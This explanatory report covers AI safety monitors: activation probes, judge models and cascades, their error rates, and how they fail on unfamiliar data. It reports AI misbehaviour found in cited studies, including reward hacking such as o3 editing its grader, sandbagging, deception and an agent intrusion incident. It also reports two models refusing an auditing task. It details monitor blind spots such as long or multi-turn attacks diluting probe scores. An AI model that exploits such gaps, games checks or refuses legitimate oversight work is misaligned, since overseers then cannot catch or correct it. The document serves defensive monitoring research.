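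Each setting compares three monitors: one that sees only the visible text, a probe, and a combination of the two. For high-stakes inputs, the text monitor uses only the words. In the other settings, it also uses predictions from a 14-billion-parameter language model. The combination uses *late fusion*, in which the text monitor and the probe each produce a score and another model combines them. That model learns from scores on cases that neither monitor trained on, so it doesn't learn to rely on a monitor that memorised its training cases.

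Gao set the thresholds on separate harmless cases, aiming for 95% confidence that the false positive rate would stay below a limit of 5% or 10%, and then applied them to the test cases. The table gives the detection rates, with the false positive rates on the test cases in brackets:

| Setting | Monitor | AUC | 5% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Text | 0.94 | 38% (0.3%) | 67% (5.0%) |
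| | Probe | 0.94 | 50% (1.0%) | 65% (2.0%) |
| | Both | 0.96 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| Refusals | Text | 0.90 | 61% (4.7%) | 74% (11.8%) |
| | Probe | 0.93 | 72% (1.8%) | 78% (8.7%) |
| | Both | 0.93 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| Planted instructions | Text | 0.79 | 5% (2.7%) | 58% (20.0%) |
| | Probe | 0.80 | 5% (0%) | 53% (18.7%) |
| | Both | 0.80 | 3% (0%) | 58% (20.0%) |
| Browser tasks | Text | 0.85 | no threshold | no threshold |
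| | Probe | 0.87 | no threshold | no threshold |
| | Both | 0.87 | no threshold | no threshold |

Adding the probe to the text monitor helped in the first two settings. On high-stakes inputs, it raised detection by 26 points at the 5% limit (95% interval 15 to 43). At the 10% limit the gain was 8 points, and the interval included zero. On refusals, the gains at the same two limits were 11 and 4 points, and both intervals were above zero. Some of the refusal requests had also appeared in the training data, but removing them left gains of 8 and 3 points. On planted instructions, the probe added nothing at either limit.

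The largest gain was over the weakest text monitor, so a better monitor reading the same text might have closed part of the gap. As Gao points out, a model computes its activations from the text in its context. In principle, a good enough monitor that sees all of that text could do as well as any probe. The practical reason to use a probe is that it may extract the information more easily, with little extra computation.

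AUC failed most clearly with another probe on the planted instructions, one that averaged activations over the whole request. Its AUC on individual attempts was 0.92, the best in that setting, but at the 5% limit it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent had carried out the attacker's instructions at least once.

Two of Gao's calculations bear on any detector. One gives the number of harmless cases needed to set a threshold. Suppose an engineer takes $m$ independent harmless cases and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. If a threshold really has a false positive rate of $\alpha$, the chance that all $m$ cases stay at or below it is $(1-\alpha)^m$. For 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than $\alpha$, that chance must be at most 5%:

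$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

A 5% limit therefore needs at least 59 harmless cases, and a 10% limit needs at least 29. The browser setting had only 23, so the table has no thresholds for it. By the same formula, the 1% rate in the running example needs at least 299 independent harmless sessions, and a 0.1% rate needs at least 2,995. Meeting these minimums doesn't ensure that the detector will catch anything.

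Checking a session repeatedly can raise the chance of a false alarm. If a detector checks a harmless session $n$ times, each with false positive rate $p$, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-(1-p)^n$, or about 40% for ten checks at a 5% rate. The 1% rate in the running example is per session. If it were per step, a harmless session of 50 steps would have about a 40% chance of raising an alarm, and the likelihood ratio could not exceed about 2.5. Errors within a session are probably not independent, so the true chance could be as low as 1% or higher than 40%. The only way to find out is to count false alarms per session.

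Gao concludes that none of the four settings supports a valid alarm policy, partly because the policy had to detect at least 80% of cases. Gao fixed that requirement in advance but does not present it as a universal standard. The combined monitor for refusals fell short of it, catching 72% at a false positive rate of 2.4%, but many overseers would welcome the resulting likelihood ratio of about 30. The point about AUC doesn't depend on the 80% requirement. For high-stakes inputs, the false positive rates at the 5% limit appear to come from only one to three false alarms each, so a likelihood ratio computed from them would be very rough.

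### What reviewers face when models audit agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR investigated. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help analyse the evidence, but warned that these models were often unreliable and that one of them would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading.

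The episode prompted Hall and Thompson to rerun METR's tests on MALT with newer judges (*How reliably can AI audit AI?*, 2026). They kept METR's prompt nearly unchanged and used GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused the task. Hall and Thompson also added a second dataset, of risky behaviour by agents working for real users.

At a 5% false positive rate, the best judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. All of them recognised one flagrant case, in which OpenAI's o3 edited its grading function so that every submission would pass. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that GPT-5 detected 98% of reward hacking. In METR's original test, where GPT-5 was the strongest judge, the best result at the same false positive rate was 87%. The detection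 rate evidently depends on the details of the test as well as on the model.

The sandbagging figure is harder to interpret because the examples were artificial. METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage its tasks, then used another model to remove mentions of the instruction from Claude's reasoning. METR warns that these examples are often obvious and that real sandbagging may leave no trace in a transcript.

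OpenTools also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 40% of alarms are real. With 98% detection and a 5% false positive rate, that ratio would arise if about one record in 30 were bad. At the running example's base rate of one in 1,000, the same judge would find 98 of the 100 bad sessions in 100,000 and raise 4,995 false alarms, about 51 for each real one. Improving detection from 87% to 98% would raise the share of real alarms only from 1.7% to 1.9%, which would hardly help the reviewers, but it would reduce the number of bad sessions that nobody reviews from 13 to two.

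METR chose the 5% false-alarm rate because it estimated that its researchers could review the resulting transcripts during an evaluation. At that rate, 1,000 harmless runs produce 50 transcripts to review. A company with a million harmless sessions a day would get 50,000 false alarms daily.

Test data can hide this problem. Of the MALT records that people reviewed, 1,676 showed labelled behaviour and 1,014 were benign. On data with that mix, about 96% of the alarms from a detector with METR's sandbagging rates (78% detection and 5% false alarms) would be real. If only one session in 1,000 were bad, 1.5% of the alarms would be real. METR cautions that the frequencies in MALT are not base rates.

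Hall and Thompson conclude that the judges they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every bad case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The second use doesn't require anyone to review every alarm, because one can correct the flagged share $q$ for the known error rates:

$$\text{base rate} = \frac{q - f}{d - f}$$

In the running example, the detector flags 1.089% of sessions, and the formula recovers the true base rate of 0.1%. But if the real false positive rate were 1.1% and the overseer still believed it was 1%, the estimate would be 0.21%, about twice the true rate. If the real false positive rate were 0.9%, the estimate would be below zero. If the behaviour occurred in 10% of sessions, mistaking a false positive rate of 1.1% for 1% would move the estimate only from 10% to 10.1%.

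Prevalence estimates are therefore much more reliable for common behaviour than for rare behaviour, unless the judge raises very few false alarms. Zhang designed the rubrics with particular care to avoid false positives in severe cases. The 0.1% rate of severe overselling in Transluce's sessions includes any false positives, so the judge's false positive rate there can't have been much higher than 0.1%.

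## Testing a detector on data unlike its training data

Correcting a flagged share for known error rates works only if those rates are still accurate, and they can change when the detector runs on sessions unlike those used to measure them. In the running example, an alarm had a likelihood ratio of 90. If the same detector caught 60% of bad sessions and flagged 5% of harmless ones on a new kind of traffic, the ratio would be 12, but an alarm would look the same.

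### How a detector learns the wrong cue

Training favours any feature that separates the bad examples from the harmless ones, whether or not the developer had that feature in mind. Suppose every attack request in the training data is a command and every harmless request is a question. Let $t$ be 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise, let $c$ be 1 for a command and 0 for a question, and suppose training produces this probe:

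$$p = \sigma(-3 + t + 5c), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Attacks in the training data score 0.95 and harmless requests score 0.05. A probe with the two weights swapped would give every training example the same score, so the training data can't show which probe is better. On new data, though, the probe above gives a harmless command 0.88 and an attack phrased as a question 0.12. Both scores are wrong and nearly as confident as before, because the formula has no term for how unfamiliar an input is. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so many more probes can fit the training data equally well.

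Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found this kind of failure in probes for harmful requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets they were trained on, but one of them detected none of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, which it was not trained on. The researchers also had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these prompts. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions of two collections, the probes correctly classified at least 83% of them as harmless. The probes also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

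Each of these probes was trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset, so it only had to learn to tell the two datasets apart. A wider mixture should help, but *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts and still found a large drop in performance on datasets left out of training. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. Seven standard remedies failed to close this gap. One removed the directions in the activations that best revealed which dataset a prompt came from. This raised accuracy by 21 points on one dataset but lowered it by 34 on another, probably because some of those directions also helped to identify attacks.

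A probe can fail on new data even when the activations contain the information it needs. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a deception probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUC was 0.61 on deliberate underperformance and 0.71 and 0.87 on two tests about insider trading. Probes trained on the new datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95 on the same activations, so the first probe had learned the wrong direction from the role-playing data.

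### Kinds of change

A detector may stay accurate when its data changes in one way and fail when it changes in another. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on examples in one language and tested them on others, using English, French, German and Hindi. They found that changes in language, tone and length had no significant effect on accuracy. However, the examples were only about 20 to 200 words long, and the same model had written all of them.

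A detector's performance on new data depends heavily on the data's format. One of Fomin's probes, trained without any of the Enron company's emails, flagged 17% of those harmless emails. Another, trained without one collection of ordinary instructions, flagged only 0.4% of that collection. Kumar (2026), cited in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), found that a change of style alone reduced the performance of probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance.

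A detector can still work well on topics it wasn't trained on. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones in five areas, including definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds. Probes trained in any one area worked well in the others.

A detector's performance can also change with the model it monitors. Fomin trained probes on several models using the same method, and they detected 98.9% of one held-out set of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B but none on Qwen 3.5 2B. Further training can also change the features a probe relies on. Ying and colleagues trained probes on factual and similar statements, then tested them on sycophantic lies, in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. The AUC was 0.74 on the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 on the chat version. However, *Monitoring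 Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* reports detectors that kept working on fine-tuned variants absent from their training data. A developer can't know whether a detector still works after an update without running the tests again.

### The Gemini probes and long prompts

Kramár and colleagues, who built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, give the most detailed public account of testing a detector on prompts much longer than its training data. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 mostly short prompts. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens each, while the long harmless prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000. The researchers made long prompts by adding whole code repositories to short requests. Training directly on such prompts was possible but cost 22 times as much because the activations didn't fit in the chips' memory.

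The trouble comes from pooling, the step that turns a score for every token into one score for the prompt. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 10 each, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. (These numbers and those in the next calculation are invented.) In a prompt of $n$ tokens, the average is

$$\frac{50 \times 10 - (n-50)}{n} = \frac{550}{n} - 1$$

The average is 4.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens. It falls below zero once the prompt passes 550 tokens, and at 900,000 tokens it is almost exactly −1, the average for a harmless prompt.

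An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns which tokens deserve more weight. This delays the problem without removing it. If each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the request's share of the total weight is

$$\frac{50 \times 1000}{50 \times 1000 + (n-50)}$$

That is 98% in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only 5% in one of 900,000.

Kramár and colleagues therefore tried a design they call MultiMax, which uses the highest token score instead of an average. Extra text can't dilute a maximum, but each extra token adds a chance of a stray high score, just as each repeated check on a session adds a chance of a false alarm. One version missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. They chose a compromise that takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result.

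The table compares three probes with two Gemini models that judged the same prompts. The first four rows give the share of harmless prompts flagged, and the rest give the share of attacks missed.

| Type of data | Average | Attention | Ten-token windows | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: short coding prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmless: short security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 25.5% |
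| Harmless: security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% | 14.8% |
| Harmless: long coding prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Attacks: short | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 11.4% |
| Attacks: over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% | 27.4% |
| Attacks: long | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% | 55.4% |
| Attacks: known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Attacks: disguised by Gemini | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% | 41.8% |

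(A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards.) The windows cut the misses on long attacks from 88% to 3%, but they didn't reduce misses on disguised attacks and still missed a quarter of attacks spread over several turns. An attention probe trained on long prompts showed the same pattern, missing 1% of the long attacks and 29% of the multi-turn ones, so length and number of turns are evidently separate problems. Every percentage in the row for security conversations is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests a sample of about 61 conversations, so small differences in that row mean little.

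The judges failed on some of the same data. Flash-Lite missed more than half the long attacks, and Flash flagged a fifth of the harmless security conversations. A designer can't assume that a general model will be right when the input is unlike a probe's training data.

The researchers also combined all the error rates into one number, giving false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of misses. The attention probe's combined error was 3.5%, slightly better than Flash-Lite's. The probe had missed 88% of the long attacks, but someone choosing a detector by the combined number alone would not have seen that.

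### Probes trained on synthetic examples

Developers often have few real examples of the behaviour they want to detect, so they have a language model write some. McKenzie and colleagues did this for high-stakes interactions, in which a model's response could lead to significant harm. GPT-4o's first attempts relied on particular words to signal high or low stakes. The researchers then had it write varied situations before writing the requests, and removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily.

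The researchers tested the probes, which read the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, on six outside datasets that included medical notes, conversations with tool use and deliberate attempts to provoke a model. The mean AUC was above 0.91. A word-counting classifier trained on the same examples did significantly worse, so the probes had learned more than vocabulary. But at a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. The test was also easier than live traffic would be, because GPT-4o had labelled both the training and the test data, and the researchers had discarded cases it rated ambiguous.

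The researchers used samples from four of the datasets during development and held out two others entirely. On one of the held-out datasets, the probes beat every alternative except prompted Llama 70B. On the other, a mental health dataset, they did worse than nearly all the alternatives. The researchers don't know why the results differed. Some words also misled the attention probe. It rated a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and changed its rating when the researchers deleted "emergency".

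Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting to the training data noticeably improved the probes. With more examples, the probes outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. The synthetic data remained useful even with 256 real examples.

In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire subtracted a model's average activations on one group of short synthetic code examples from those on another. The resulting direction responded strongly to ordinary internet text about manufacturers who design computers to be fast in speed tests but not in everyday use, and about an image-translation program that cheated by hiding information in its output. Neither passage resembles the training code, which is good evidence that the direction represents something more general than coding style. Goodfire reports that its probes generalize well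 beyond their training data and catch cases that monitors reading the chain of thought miss.

Those two passages discuss cheating but aren't examples of it. An agent will also discuss cheating when it repairs a weak grading script or warns the user that a test is easy to game. Any such probe needs to be tested on sessions like these, because its false positive rate there may be well above its rate on ordinary coding. The base rate of cheating in the test data also matters. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs by three open models on three benchmarks, and at such rates most alarms would be real even from a mediocre detector.

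### Conflicting results on deception

Deception probes have had the best and the worst results on new data. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* trained probes on simple instructions and role-playing, then tested them on Llama 3.3 70B in more realistic settings, such as concealing insider trading. The AUCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. Yoo and Skapars used some of the same datasets with an 8-billion-parameter model and got the much lower figures above, so the monitored model may account for part of the difference.

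Probes do worse on other kinds of lie. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUC of about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has been shown to know. A standard probe had an AUC of 0.12, far worse than chance, because it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe at another layer ranked the answers well but caught none of the lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary replies. Reading the transcript doesn't help either, because "I do not know the answer" reads the same whether or not it is true.

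Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, conclude that developers should build separate probes for the kinds of deception they fear. A single probe for all kinds improved the AUC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108, although they used the test results to pick those probes. Ying and colleagues seem to disagree, since they trained one probe on all their kinds of statement and lie, and it did well on every one. This shows that a common direction exists, but it doesn't show that the probe would catch a kind of lie missing from its training data.

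Probes can still outperform judges. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes trained to detect falsehoods monitored agents that sabotaged their tasks. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe for each agent flagged a larger share of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor running on Kimi K3 did. The lead reached 25 to 28 percentage points on one large agent. Picking the best of several probe designs inflates the probes' results somewhat, but is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

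### A test procedure

The basic step is to hold out whole datasets instead of random rows. With $K$ datasets, the evaluator trains the detector $K$ times, each time leaving out a different dataset and testing on it. If several datasets contain the same type of attack, the evaluator leaves them all out together, because otherwise the detector will have trained on examples very similar to the test cases. The evaluator chooses the threshold without looking at the held-out data and reports each result separately, since an average can hide a dataset on which the detector catches nothing.

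Two simple classifiers help to interpret the results. The first uses only word counts. If it does as well as the detector, the test may not require anything deeper than vocabulary. The second predicts which dataset each case came from. Fomin built one using the same activations as the probe, and it was right 89% of the time. When sources are that easy to tell apart, a good score on random rows is weak evidence that a detector has learned to recognise attacks.

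The harmless cases need as much care as the bad ones. They should include some that share the attacks' wording, topic and format, such as the harmless security questions that cybersecurity experts selected and labelled for the Gemini tests. Matched pairs are better still. Al Zami and colleagues collected 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." Several of their detectors had looked promising on the full dataset, but with Llama 70B they did no better on these replies than directions chosen at random. Testers can isolate the effect of length by putting the same request, otherwise unchanged, in prompts of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens.

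A detector may fail on a held-out set only because the activations have shifted in scale. To check for this, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) scores each new dataset twice, first standardising the activations with the training data's statistics and then with the new data's own. A much better second score suggests that the learned direction still works and the scaling needs correction.

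False positives need another measurement on live traffic, and this is cheaper than it sounds. If a detector flags a share $q$ of a random sample, the base rate is $b$ and the detection rate is $d$, then the false positive rate is

$$f = \frac{q - bd}{1-b}$$

Suppose a detector that should flag 1% of harmless sessions flags 3% of live sessions. If at most one session in 1,000 is bad, the false positive rate must be between 2.9% and 3.0%, whatever the detection rate is. The developer can work this out without labeling any sessions. Even if the detection rate is unchanged, the likelihood ratio of an alarm has fallen from 90 to about 31. The developer can raise the threshold until the detector flags 1% again, but that will lower the detection rate by an unknown amount.

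Live traffic is poorly suited to measuring detection because bad sessions are rare. If one in 1,000 is bad, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 to find 30. A practical substitute is to plant known bad cases in realistic material, as Kramár and colleagues did with code repositories.

The last step is to record the conditions under which the detector is valid. The record should name the monitored model and its version, the threshold, and the lengths, languages and formats in the test data, with both error rates for each. The detector's performance under any condition not in the record should be treated as unknown, and the whole record becomes provisional when the model's version changes. Fomin adds that even a good result on held-out datasets is little evidence of how the detector will perform against attackers who adapt to it, and that the test will understate the detector's errors on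 unfamiliar data if all the datasets came from similar methods.

### Whether a judge can notice

A judge that receives only "probe score: 0.12" can't distinguish a reliable low score from the mistakenly low score that the hypothetical probe gave to an attack phrased as a question. A cascade that sends the judge only cases with uncertain scores would not send it this attack.

The judge could use the record of validity to compare the case with the tested conditions. Length, language and format are visible in the text, and ordinary code can check length and language more reliably than a judge can. The judge is more useful for changes that are hard to put into a rule, such as a conversation that turns from security training to something else. It can't detect that an update has shifted the model's internal features, so the tool must report which model version it was tested on and which one it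 is reading.

Yoo and Skapars provide some evidence that a language model can predict what will transfer. They split the role-playing activations into 100 components, the directions along which the activations varied most. For each component, a language model described the examples at the two extremes and rated how well the contrast would carry over to other settings. Yoo and Skapars then retrained the probe on the 19 highest-rated components. Its AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.88 on one insider-trading test, but only from 0.61 to 0.66 on deliberate underperformance, the data that differed most from the training scenarios. A better choice of components could have reached 0.83 there.

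The tool could also measure unfamiliarity directly, for instance by calculating how far a case's activations are from those in the training data. Activations reveal so much about which dataset a prompt came from that this measure would probably detect many changes of format. A large distance would not show that the score is wrong, since Fomin's Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in a dataset it was not trained on. But nobody has measured the error rates for cases far from the training data, so the tool should report them as "outside tested range", a third result alongside alarm and no alarm.

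Showing the judge which words produced the score would also help. This is easy with the Gemini probe because its highest-scoring window is only ten tokens long. A judge that saw "emergency exit doors" as the reason for a high-stakes alarm could probably dismiss it. For the false denials of knowledge, the words would be "I do not know the answer", and the judge would learn nothing new from them.

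## Ordering the checks so that costly judgment is used sparingly

Developers usually limit the expense of a judge model with a cascade, in which the judge reads only the sessions that a cheap detector flags. A developer who distrusts the detector's scores could have the judge read every session, but the judge may cost a hundred times as much to run as the detector.

### What a cascade costs and what it finds

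The detector in the running example flags 90% of bad sessions and 1% of harmless ones. Suppose it costs one unit per session, while a judge costs 100 units and flags 80% of bad sessions and 1% of harmless ones. (The judge's figures are invented too.) Of a million sessions, 1,000 are bad.

The detector reads all the sessions, using a million units. It flags 900 bad sessions and 9,990 harmless ones and clears the rest. The judge then reads the 10,890 flagged sessions, using another 1.09 million units, and flags 720 of the bad ones and about 100 of the harmless ones. Those 820 sessions go to people. The whole process uses about 2.1 million units. If the judge read every session, it would use 100 million units and find 800 bad sessions, so the cascade finds 80 fewer but uses 98% fewer units.

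In general, the average cost per session is

$$C = c_1 + r\,c_2, \qquad r = b\,d_1 + (1-b)\,f_1$$

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the detector and the judge, $r$ is the share of sessions the detector flags, $b$ is the base rate, and $d_1$ and $f_1$ are the detector's detection and false positive rates. When bad sessions are rare, $r$ is close to $f_1$, so most of the sessions the judge reviews are false alarms.

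The cascade also helps the people who review its alarms. The judge alone would flag 9,990 harmless sessions, and only 7% of its alarms would be real, compared with 88% in the cascade.

These results assume that the detector and the judge make independent errors. The judge must be as likely to flag a bad session that the detector missed as one that it caught, and the same must hold for false alarms on harmless sessions. In practice their errors probably overlap, since some bad sessions are blatant and others subtle. The assumption makes little difference to detection here, because the cascade finds 800 bad sessions if the detector flags every one that the judge can recognise, and 700 if the judge could have recognised all 100 that the detector missed. False alarms depend on it much more. If the same harmless sessions mislead both components, perhaps because both react to the vocabulary of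 hacking, the judge confirms all 9,990 false alarms and the share of alarms that are real falls back to 7%.

Anthropic's auto mode, which vets a coding agent's riskier actions, runs a fast filter before a slower check. The filter alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real oversteps. Adding the slower check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Real oversteps were then about 200 times as likely to be flagged as harmless actions, up from about 11 times with the filter alone. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real oversteps.

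A detector that only decides what the judge reads can afford many more false alarms than one whose alarms go straight to people. The table applies the detector's three thresholds to the million sessions:

| Detector's threshold | Sessions the judge reads | Cost (million units) | Bad sessions found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (60% and 0.1%) | 1,599 | 1.2 | 480 | 10 |
| Middle (90% and 1%) | 10,890 | 2.1 | 720 | 100 |
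| Loose (98% and 10%) | 100,880 | 11.1 | 784 | 999 |
| No detector | 1,000,000 | 100 | 800 | 9,990 |

Moving from strict to middle takes about 3,900 units for each additional bad session found, moving from middle to loose takes about 141,000, and dropping the detector altogether takes 5.6 million.

A larger budget could also go to a better judge instead of a looser threshold. Suppose this judge uses 1,000 units per session and catches 95% of the bad sessions it reads. If it read only the sessions flagged at the detector's middle threshold, it would find 855 bad sessions, more than the weaker judge finds by reading every session, and would use about 12 million units.

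### Where the savings came from in Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports real costs for a cascade. Anthropic uses these classifiers to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version added 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of production traffic. The researchers then built an "exchange classifier", a small Claude model that reads each response together with the request that prompted it. It protected better than the earlier version but cost about 50% more.

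To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of an updated exchange classifier. The smaller one used about a third as much compute, and they set its threshold to flag the vast majority of known harmful examples. It passed about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the two together use an average of $\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 \approx 0.43$ units. The smaller classifier accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share they report.

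The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier. Updating the larger classifier had already cut compute to a third without any cascade, so the cascade only roughly halved what remained. It could not save much more because the classifier that read everything used most of the remaining compute. Even if that classifier had passed nothing on, compute use would have fallen by less than another quarter.

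The production version therefore starts with a probe, which takes far less compute to run. The second stage combines a probe's score with a separate classifier's score. This version uses over 40 times less compute than the original exchange classifier and eight times less than the cascade without probes.

The researchers ran the classifier on production traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. That is 500 flags per million exchanges, whereas the earlier version would have refused 3,800. Even if every flag were mistaken, the false positive rate would be about 0.05%. The flag rate doesn't measure misses, though, since a classifier that flagged nothing would have a rate of zero and miss everything it should catch.

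### Letting the detector decide the clear cases

In the cascades above, every alarm needs the judge's agreement, so a bad session that the judge can't recognise gets through even if the detector is almost certain about it. The two-threshold rule that Kramár and colleagues used for Gemini avoids this. For a probe score $s$ and thresholds $\tau_1 < \tau_2$:

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{clear} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the judge's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

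In the running example, let $\tau_1$ be the middle threshold and $\tau_2$ the strict one. The detector alone flags 600 bad sessions and 999 harmless ones. Another 300 bad sessions and 8,991 harmless ones score between the thresholds. The judge reads those and flags 240 of the bad sessions and about 90 of the harmless ones.

The system now finds 840 bad sessions, more than the judge would find by reading everything, and costs slightly less than the one-threshold cascade because the judge reads fewer sessions. But nothing filters the detector's own false alarms, so total false alarms rise from 100 to 1,089 and the share of alarms that are real falls from 88% to 44%. A developer who blocks flagged sessions automatically may find that unacceptable, while one who sends them to reviewers may not mind.

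Kramár and colleagues found that when their best probe deferred to Gemini 2.5 Flash on 8% of cases, the cascade had lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. They also report a cascade that beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The probe costs over 10,000 times less than Flash, so nearly all of a cascade's cost comes from the cases it defers. If every case costs Flash about the same to judge, the cheaper cascade deferred only about 2% of them.

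The rule works only if the probe's mistakes mostly have middling scores. That is plausible for inputs like the training data, where a middling score usually means that the features conflict. On unfamiliar inputs, a probe can give an extreme score and still be wrong, as the Gemini probes that averaged over long prompts did. A user or reviewer will see the result of a mistakenly high score, but a mistakenly low score clears the case, so nobody looks at it again.

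### What later stages never see

The one-threshold cascade misses 280 bad sessions. The judge reviews 180 of them and wrongly clears them, while the other 100 never reach the judge, so improving it would not catch them.

The cascade's own records don't reveal those 100 sessions. An overseer who carefully checks the judge's work will find that it catches 80% of the bad sessions it reads, and may assume that the whole system also catches 80%, when it actually catches 72%. If the developer then retrains the detector on the judge's verdicts, the new detector will learn only from sessions the old one flagged, and will probably miss the same kinds of bad sessions.

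One remedy is to send the judge a random sample of what the detector cleared. In the example, the detector clears 989,110 sessions. A 5% sample has about 49,456, of which five are bad, and the judge catches about four. The sample costs 4.9 million units, more than twice as much as the cascade itself, so it is a terrible way to find bad sessions. But it does allow the overseer to estimate how many the detector missed:

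$$\text{missed} \approx \frac{\text{bad sessions found in the sample}}{0.05 \times 0.8} = \frac{4}{0.04} = 100$$

Similarly, the cascade found 720 bad sessions, so the detector must have flagged about $720/0.8 = 900$ bad ones. The estimated miss rate is 100 in 1,000, or 10%, which is correct.

A single sample gives only a rough estimate. About 96% of the time, the judge will by chance catch between one and eight bad sessions, which puts the estimated miss rate between 3% and 18%. Repeating the exercise over ten million sessions narrows the range to about 7–13%. The judge will also flag around 495 harmless sessions in each sample, so people have to check about 499 alarms to confirm the four real ones, which takes 83 hours at ten minutes each. Without this check, applying the formula to all 499 alarms would give an estimate of more than 12,000 missed sessions.

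The overseer could find more bad sessions without reading more in total by concentrating on scores just below the threshold. In the example, 80 of the 100 missed bad sessions are among the 89,990 sessions that score between the loose and middle thresholds. A judge that read half of these would catch about 32 bad sessions. But it could then read almost none of the lowest-scoring sessions, which include the bad ones that the detector confidently gets wrong. A sensible plan would sample heavily just below the threshold and lightly elsewhere, then weight each finding to account for how likely the overseer was to sample it.

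Any such estimate also depends on the judge's detection rate. If the sessions the detector misses are subtle, the judge may catch far fewer than 80% of them, and the overseer will then underestimate how many the detector missed. The overseer can measure the judge's rate separately by planting known bad sessions among the cleared ones.

Sampling single sessions can't reveal harm that only appears across several. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes this gap in safeguards for business customers whose data Anthropic doesn't keep. The existing checks examined one request at a time, but an operation can consist of many requests that each look harmless. In November 2026 Anthropic added an automated layer that looks for patterns across requests stored in the customer's own cloud. When it finds one, it creates a report without the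 prompts or responses for the customer's security team. A judge that reviewed only what a request-by-request detector flagged would miss these operations, however capable it was, because the detector wouldn't flag any of the individual requests.

### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI has moved from a single reviewing model towards a longer cascade. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the company's system as of March 2026, in which a strong model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed the sessions of internal coding agents after they ended. It read the agents' reasoning and tool use, and sent suspicious cases to people.

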